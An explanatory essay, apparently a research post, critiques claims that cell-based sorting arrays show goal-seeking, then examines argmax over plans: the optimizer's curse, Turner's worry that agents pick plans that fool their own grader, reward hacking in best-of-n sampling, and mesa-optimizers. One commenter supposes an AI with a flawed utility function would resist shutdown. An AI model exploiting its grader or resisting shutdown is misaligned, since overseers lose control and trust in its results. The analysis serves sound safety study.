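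Zhang and colleagues ran each version 100 times on arrays of 100 numbers and compared it with the ordinary algorithm. All three versions sorted the arrays. The bubble and insertion versions made about 2,450 and 2,480 swaps on average, which did not differ significantly from the ordinary algorithms. Similar counts are expected because a shuffled list of 100 numbers has 2,475 pairs in the wrong order on average, and swapping two out-of-order neighbours corrects exactly one. The selection version made about 1,100 swaps, roughly 11 times as many as ordinary selection sort. When they also counted comparisons, the bubble and insertion versions took fewer steps than the ordinary algorithms, by factors of 1.5 and 2.03, and the selection version took 1.17 times as many as ordinary selection sort.

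They then froze some of the cells. A movable frozen cell never starts a swap, but other cells can swap with it. An immovable one stays where it is. The table shows the average number of cells that were smaller than their left neighbour at the end.

| Frozen cells | Bubble, movable | Selection, movable | Bubble, immovable | Selection, immovable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.0 |
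| 2 | 0.8 | 4.36 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 13.24 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

The cell-based versions made fewer errors than the ordinary algorithms in every case, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the cell-based versions tolerate errors better. But the sorting rules explain much of the table. Under the bubble rule, no number can cross an immovable frozen cell, so the numbers on each side get sorted separately. This usually leaves one error on each side, or about two per frozen cell. Under the selection rule, numbers can jump over the frozen cell, so usually only that cell is out of place.

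This way of counting errors also makes the bubble version look better than it is. With one wall in the middle of the array, the table shows about two errors, but about 1,270 pairs of numbers are still in the wrong order at the end, roughly half as many as in a shuffled list.

The reported average of 2.64 errors for the bubble version with three movable frozen cells is hard to reconcile with the rules. This version should get stuck only where two frozen cells are side by side in the wrong order, because an unfrozen cell in the pair would start the swap. Three frozen cells can produce at most two such errors, so either the simulation didn't follow the rule exactly or some runs stopped too early.

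### Delayed gratification

Zhang and colleagues claim that the arrays can temporarily move away from their goal to get around a frozen cell, a behaviour they call delayed gratification. They measure progress by "sortedness", the percentage of cells in the right order relative to their left neighbour, and look for times when it falls and then rises. They score each of these by subtracting the fall from the rise and dividing the result by the fall. If sortedness falls by 2 points and then rises by 5, the score is 1.5.

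The bubble version's average score rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.29 with one, 0.32 with two and 0.37 with three. The insertion version's average rose from 1.1 to 1.19, and the selection version showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues argue that the arrays are not just wandering at random, because they backtrack more when there are more obstacles.

However, most of the effect appears even without an obstacle, and it depends on how we measure progress. In the list 3, 4, 1, 2, bubble sort swaps the 4 and the 1 to get 3, 1, 4, 2. Sortedness falls from 75% to 50%, because two cells are now smaller than their left neighbour instead of one. But the number of pairs in the wrong order also falls, from four to three. Under the bubble and insertion rules, every swap reduces that number by one, with or without frozen cells, so by this measure these arrays never move away from their goal.

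A sort can also move away from the sorted order when nothing is in its way. The *Addendum to "Is this the simplest (and most surprising) sorting algorithm ever?"* gives a sort with two nested loops that go through all pairs of positions i and j and swap the items whenever the one at i is smaller. Given the sorted list 2, 4, 7, 9, it first produces 9, 2, 4, 7 and then puts the list back in order. The loops do this to every sorted list of different numbers, so there is no reason to explain it as patience.

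### Do the arrays have goals?

Zhang and colleagues use "goal" in a minimal sense, to mean a target state that a system has some ability to reach despite obstacles. This is close to Flint's definition, and the sorted order fits it in the bubble version with no immovable cells. They make a stronger claim when they describe the results as implicit goal-seeking and a basic form of intelligence.

They also state that the cells' algorithms are "purely open-loop with no feedback". No cell checks whether its swap worked or whether the array is becoming more sorted. But each cell compares itself with its current neighbours before it moves, so its next move depends on the results of earlier ones. That is feedback in the ordinary sense, and it explains why the array recovers. A program that made a fixed series of swaps without comparing anything would have no feedback, and it wouldn't sort most lists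 even undisturbed.

Later attempts to reproduce the work add little evidence. *Context Completes the Rule* (2025) reports that lists of 20 numbers still get sorted when the cells are unreliable. But in its code, an unreliable cell misses some of its turns and never makes a wrong swap, so the errors slow the sort without undoing any of it. It also reports that arrays with mixed rules tend towards order, but gives no error figures. Some positions in those arrays never start a swap, and the code doesn't let any other position make that swap, so numbers can't cross there.

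Critics have focused on a different result. When Zhang and colleagues mixed bubble and selection cells in one array, cells with the same rule tended to cluster together partway through the sort. At the peak, 72% of neighbours matched, compared with 50% at the start and a peak of 65% in a control where the cells had different labels but all followed the same rule. In *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim summarises an objection from the podcaster Brett Hall, who argues that giving each number its own rule creates a new system, and that researchers have known for decades that simple local rules can produce complex patterns. Zhang and colleagues also suggest an ordinary cause, that cells with the faster rule reach their places first.

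The first part of the objection applies better to selection sort, where the new version makes 11 times as many swaps, than to bubble sort, which compares neighbours in both versions. Ordinary bubble sort also recovers from a swap without anyone treating its numbers as agents. The computer scientist Seth Chaiken is more sympathetic to Levin's wider ideas, but his *Surveying Michael Levin's Latent Platonic Spaces* (2025) describes the experiments as runs of "randomized parallel sorting algorithms" and compares the results to patterns that mathematicians already study. Zhang and colleagues call their algorithms deterministic, but each cell runs in its own thread, so the rules don't fix the order the cells act in.

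Describing the algorithm as having a goal would be useful if it predicted something that the rules don't make obvious. Here it predicts less well than the rules do. No number in the bubble-sort array can ever get past an immovable cell, but someone who thought the array was trying to become sorted might expect some of them to.

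## Why does argmax over plans cause concern when argmax over a list does not?

Nobody fears a scan for the largest number, yet the ideal agent in decision theory textbooks also chooses by picking the largest of a set of numbers. For each action a, it considers every possible outcome s, multiplies the outcome's probability by its utility (how much the agent values it), and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total, which is its expected utility:

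a* = argmax over a of Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

Suppose the agent has four plans, each with a utility of 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If their chances of success are 30%, 90%, 40% and 70%, their expected utilities are 3, 9, 4 and 7. To choose a plan, the agent can run the ordinary scan on those four numbers, which makes three comparisons and returns the 9.

The selecting step is the same in both cases, so any cause for concern must come from the options and their scores. A number in a list is its own score, so the scan can't overestimate the 9. The agent's 9 is a prediction based on a model of the world that may be mistaken. If the plan's real chance of success is 50%, its expected utility is only 5, and the plan that scored 7 would have been better. The agent also carries out the winning plan, while the scan only returns a number.

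### Selecting for errors

Errors in the scores matter more when there are more options. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and each plan's score is its true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. Argmax picks the plan with the largest error. On average, that plan's score exceeds its true value by about 1.5 standard deviations of the error. The excess rises to about 3.2 with 1,000 plans and 4.9 with a million. This effect is called the optimizer's curse.

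By itself, the curse leads to disappointment but not to bad choices. Suppose the plans' true values vary as much as the errors in their scores. The best-scoring of ten plans is then about 1.1 standard deviations better than the average plan, and its score overstates its value by the same amount. With 1,000 plans, both figures rise to 2.3, so considering more plans still helps, although the winner falls further short of its score.

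The choice itself can go wrong when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose the true values of plans average 5, with a standard deviation of 2. One plan scores 9, with an error standard deviation of 4, and another scores 7, with an error standard deviation of 1. The best estimate moves each score towards 5, and moves the less reliable one further. The 9 becomes 5.8 and the 7 becomes 6.6, so the agent should choose the plan that scored 7. This is still an argmax, but over corrected scores. The correction works only if the agent knows how reliable its scores are.

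In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the curse in language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher on a small set of questions. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of the new versions were real improvements, depending on the model and task. With 16 questions, the final version's score exceeded its accuracy on 600 other questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Chance affects scores much more on a short test. If a model gets half of all questions right, its score has a standard deviation of 12.5 points on 16 questions and about 3 on 256.

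Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a new version, including one that corrected the scores in roughly the way described above. Over whole runs, none of these rules did better than keeping the version that scored highest.

### The best-graded of all plans

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* that the problem becomes extreme when an agent chooses the highest-graded of all possible plans. Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds, and it grades each plan by the number of diamonds it predicts the plan will produce. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans. Turner expects some of these to get enormous grades for reasons unrelated to diamonds. A plan might produce objects that the grader misclassifies as diamonds. An argmax over all plans will choose such a plan if it has the highest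 grade.

This argument depends on errors larger than ordinary noise. If the errors were normally distributed, the highest grade among 10²⁰ equally good plans would exceed that plan's true value by only about 9 standard deviations. Turner is concerned that a few plans have errors far larger than a normal distribution would produce. Such errors seem plausible when a grader has to judge plans unlike any it has seen, but whether they occur depends on the grader, not on the loop that picks the highest grade.

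One commenter replied that an agent could foresee the problem by predicting the results of its method for choosing plans, as well as the results of each plan. It would predict that grading every plan and taking the best would lead it to a plan that its grader had wrongly rated highest, so it would use another method. Turner largely agrees. He objects to designing an agent to choose plans this way, and he thinks a reflective agent would avoid parts of the plan space where it expected to deceive itself.

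Another commenter objected that an agent that rules out some plans still takes the argmax of the rest. The commenter added that people do this too, and still fall for scams and cults. Turner answered that he usually considers at most three plans, and that most of the work goes into thinking of them. If three plans are equally good and the errors in their scores are normally distributed, the highest score is too high by only about 0.85 standard deviations on average. The commenter wondered whether an AI as capable as a whole society would have to search as much as that society does, and would then come across as many dangerous ideas.

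Although the number of candidates is a poor test of whether a procedure searches, it matters here because each extra candidate is another chance for the grader to make a large error. But a program that follows the slope of the grader's score upwards can reach a badly overestimated plan after examining very few candidates.

The same commenter also suggested that an AI that doesn't use argmax would lose to a competitor that does. Turner thought the opposite, because an agent that considers every plan must also spend effort protecting its grader from the worst of them.

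Another commenter suggested replacing argmax with softmax, which picks each option with a probability that rises exponentially with its score. For scores of 3, 9, 4 and 7, softmax picks the 9 about 87% of the time and the 7 about 12%. But it behaves almost exactly like argmax when the gaps are large. If the scores are 30 and 90, it picks the 30 less than once in 10²⁶ tries. The commenter who had raised competition replied that an AI with a flawed utility function would resist being shut down under either rule if it expected to lose a great deal from it.

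It is also unclear how often an overestimated plan would be dangerous. One commenter doubted that a fallible grader inside an agent's head has much to do with dangerous actions. A plan chosen by mistake might just fail to produce any diamonds. Turner replied that open-ended problems are harder to grade because more can happen in them. This reply supports his view that errors will be common, but it doesn't show that the resulting plans will be harmful.

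### Choosing tokens and choosing answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and in the simplest setting the program uses argmax to pick the one with the highest score. The vocabulary may have around 100,000 tokens, so the scan is long, but all the options are listed before it starts.

Using argmax to pick each token doesn't always produce the most likely text. Suppose a sentence starts with "The" 60% of the time and with "A" 40% of the time. The most likely next word has a 30% chance after "The" and a 90% chance after "A". The program picks "The", and the best pair it can then produce has an 18% chance, while the best pair starting with "A" has a 36% chance. If a language model plans ahead, the planning has to happen in the network that computes the scores, because the argmax step compares only single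 tokens.

In a model trained only to predict text, the scores estimate which token would come next in a document, not what will happen if someone reads the result. When developers train the model further with rewards, the scores rise for tokens that led to rewarded outputs. The loop still takes the highest score, but the scores now depend partly on the results of earlier outputs.

The second use is best-of-n sampling. The model writes n complete answers, a separate reward model scores them, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. The reward model is a network typically trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Unlike merge sort, this procedure generates complete candidates and rejects all but one.

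| Use of argmax | Options | What the score estimates | What happens to the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan of a list | stored numbers | nothing, because the number is the score | the program returns it |
| Next-token choice | all tokens in the vocabulary | how likely the token is to come next | the program adds it to the text |
| Best-of-n | n complete answers | how good people would find the answer | the user receives it |
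| Ideal agent | all available plans | how valuable the consequences would be | the agent carries it out |

### How far best-of-n can go

Researchers measure how far selection shifts a model's outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer that selection returns, we take the logarithm of how many times more likely selection made it, then average these logarithms. A common formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms.

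The formula is easy to derive if the model almost never gives the same answer twice. We rank its possible answers by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so that a single random answer is equally likely to have any rank. Choosing the best of n answers makes an answer of rank u more likely by a factor of n × uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of that factor is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n over the winners, which gives the formula. The shift is about 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000, and each further tenfold increase adds about 2.3.

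*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact. In the paper's counterexample, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward model prefers 1. With enough samples, selection returns 1 almost every time. That only doubles the probability of a 1, so the shift never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, whereas the formula gives 5.9 for 1,000 samples.

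They also proved that an answer selected from n random answers beats a fresh one at most n/(n + 1) of the time, because each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best. With ten samples, the limit is about 91%.

Best-of-n is also limited to answers the model produces, so it can return a given answer at most n times as often as the model would in a single try. If the model gives an answer once in a million tries and n is 1,000, best-of-n has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning it. An argmax over every possible answer would return it every time if it had the highest score.

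This limit helps only if the mistakes are in rare answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a model with five possible outputs. One reward model overrates two poor outputs that together make up 4% of what the model produces. At least one of them appears in about 34% of batches of ten and 98% of batches of 100, so ranking them first does more damage as n grows. Another reward model overrates the most common output, which has a probability of 50%. Selection then makes the results worse even with two samples, which raise that output's share to 75% if it has the highest score.

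### When more samples backfire

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a certain point. More samples make it more likely that at least one answer is good, but the possible loss from errors in the reward model grows with the square root of n.

Their experiments show how much the effect of selection depends on the reward model. A small language model answered primary school maths problems, and best-of-n selection picked the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers. Compared with no selection, the same selecting loop lowered accuracy by 5.6% with the smallest reward model and raised it by 13.1% with the largest. They also designed a more cautious method that gives less weight to high scores on unusual answers. With the smallest reward model, this method gained 0.9% over no selection, which is within the margin of error,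 and with the largest it did about as well as best-of-n.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains why selection can help at first and then backfire. The paper treats the scores of right and wrong answers as two separate distributions. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. The averages matter most in small batches, but the spreads matter most in large ones, because the maximum grows faster with batch size in the distribution with the larger spread.

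Suppose right answers score one point higher on average, and both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1. More samples then keep helping. If the wrong answers have a larger spread, their best score eventually catches up, at roughly

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ is the mean score, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong answers. With a standard deviation of 1.25 for the wrong answers, n* is about 3,000. With 1.5, it is only about 7. These figures are rough, and if right and wrong answers are equally common, the actual crossover comes later. But a small change in the spread clearly makes a big difference, and someone who looked only at average scores would miss it.

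Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under fairly general conditions the true quality of the selected answers switches between rising and falling at most once as the number of samples, n, grows. Developers who can measure true quality on a sample can therefore look for a single best n. In one experiment, the score was correct except for the top 5% of answers, where a higher score meant a worse answer. With about 50 or more samples, choosing with a well-tuned softmax gave true quality about 10% higher than always taking the top-scoring answer.

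An imperfect score doesn't always make large batches harmful. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) considers a checker that accepts or rejects each answer, with the program returning a random accepted one. Suppose the model is right 10% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. With one attempt, the program returns a right answer 9% of the time. This rises to about 51% with ten attempts and levels off at 67% with many more. The rate doesn't fall because the program chooses randomly among accepted answers instead of favouring those that fool the checker most.

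A perfect checker has no errors for selection to exploit. A model that is right 1% of the time will produce at least one right answer in 63% of batches of 100, and in nearly every batch of 1,000. A program that checks formal proofs can then pick out the right one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that such checkers are rare, and that most measure a proxy for correctness, which a wrong answer can satisfy.

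Sriraman and Block (2026) defend best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measured success by how often the selected answer is better than a typical one. By that measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n does as well as any method can, provided the reward model usually ranks pairs of typical answers correctly. Very large n can still lead to worse answers, but a variant avoids this by penalising answers the language model rarely gives.

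Similar problems arise outside language. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) compared several sources of candidates for training image classifiers. The scores came from a short training run, and the real results from a run 20 times as long. On one task, the scores predicted the results well, and ranking the sources by either gave nearly the same order. On another, the scores predicted almost nothing, and brute-force search over thousands of candidates had the highest average score but the worst average result. Random errors alone would have led to average results, so the brute-force candidates may have been poorer to begin with. The paper notes that testing this would require retraining a random selection of them.

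### Harmless inner objectives

So far the objective has been in a reward model separate from the language model. The 2019 definition is about objectives inside a trained network, and researchers disagree about whether a harmless objective should count.

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* reports that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers" on simple prediction tasks. The network receives a few pairs of x and y and predicts y for a new x. The earlier least-squares example fits y = bx to the points (1, 2) and (2, 3). If b starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, one step of gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors raises b to 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 3) = 0.8. For a new x of 3, the prediction is 2.4.

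A simplified attention layer can get the same number without storing b. It multiplies the new x by each earlier x and its y, adds the results, and scales the sum: 0.1 × (3 × 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 × 3) = 2.4. The researchers worked out weights that make a layer do this, and some of the networks they trained ended up with matching weights. Networks with several layers behaved much like several steps of gradient descent. In this example, further steps would take b to 1.2 and then 1.4, towards the least-squares answer of 1.6.

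The forum discussion *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* quotes two opposing reactions. The commenter davidad called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice", while nostalgebraist thought it vacuous to call such a network an optimizer. The network calculates a step for squared error and can't switch to another kind of error. Also, any program optimizes some function if we can choose one that is highest when the program does what it does.

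Nostalgebraist's second point is correct but doesn't settle the question. Scientists were already using squared error to fit formulas to data, so nobody invented it afterwards to match the network's behaviour, and extra layers do bring the predictions closer to the best fit. But the weighted sum gives the same answer whether or not we describe it as a step towards a goal, and no part of the layer has to compute the error.

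Another commenter accepted the word "optimizer" but thought it missed what people worry about. They argued that the danger comes from objectives that depend on the real-world consequences of an output, and that minimizing something like (x² − 2)² is perfectly safe. Someone replied that the 2019 definition doesn't mention consequences, and that requiring them would exclude the training process itself. The commenter answered that such training processes are also unlikely to be dangerous unless something in them evaluates consequences.

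These commenters largely agree about what the networks do. None of them thinks that the networks weigh up consequences, and most of their disagreement is about whether "optimizer" should imply danger. The experiments show that training can produce an internal optimization process for small regression problems, which weakens the argument that such processes are too inefficient for training to find. They are much weaker evidence that training will produce a process whose objective concerns the world.

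### Search and danger are separate questions

Search is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be dangerous. A loop that keeps the best of a million numbers tries every candidate, and the worst it can do is return the wrong number. The agent that heads for red objects in a maze would be just as misguided if it followed a simple rule like "turn towards anything red". A controller that follows a fixed table can give a patient a fatal dose without searching at all.

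The danger doesn't depend on the selection method. The ideal agent could scan its plans for the one with the highest expected utility, or merge sort them by expected utility and take the first, and it would carry out the same plan either way. If merge sort isn't search, then the agent that sorts selects its plan without searching, but it is no safer than the one that scans.

To judge the risk from an argmax in a trained network, a researcher therefore needs to know what the options stand for, what the scores predict, how wrong the scores can be, and what happens after the network chooses. Finding the argmax isn't enough, because the networks that find the largest of four numbers contain one, and so does any language model that picks its most likely token. A network that scores plans by their effects on people deserves close attention even if it considers only two plans.
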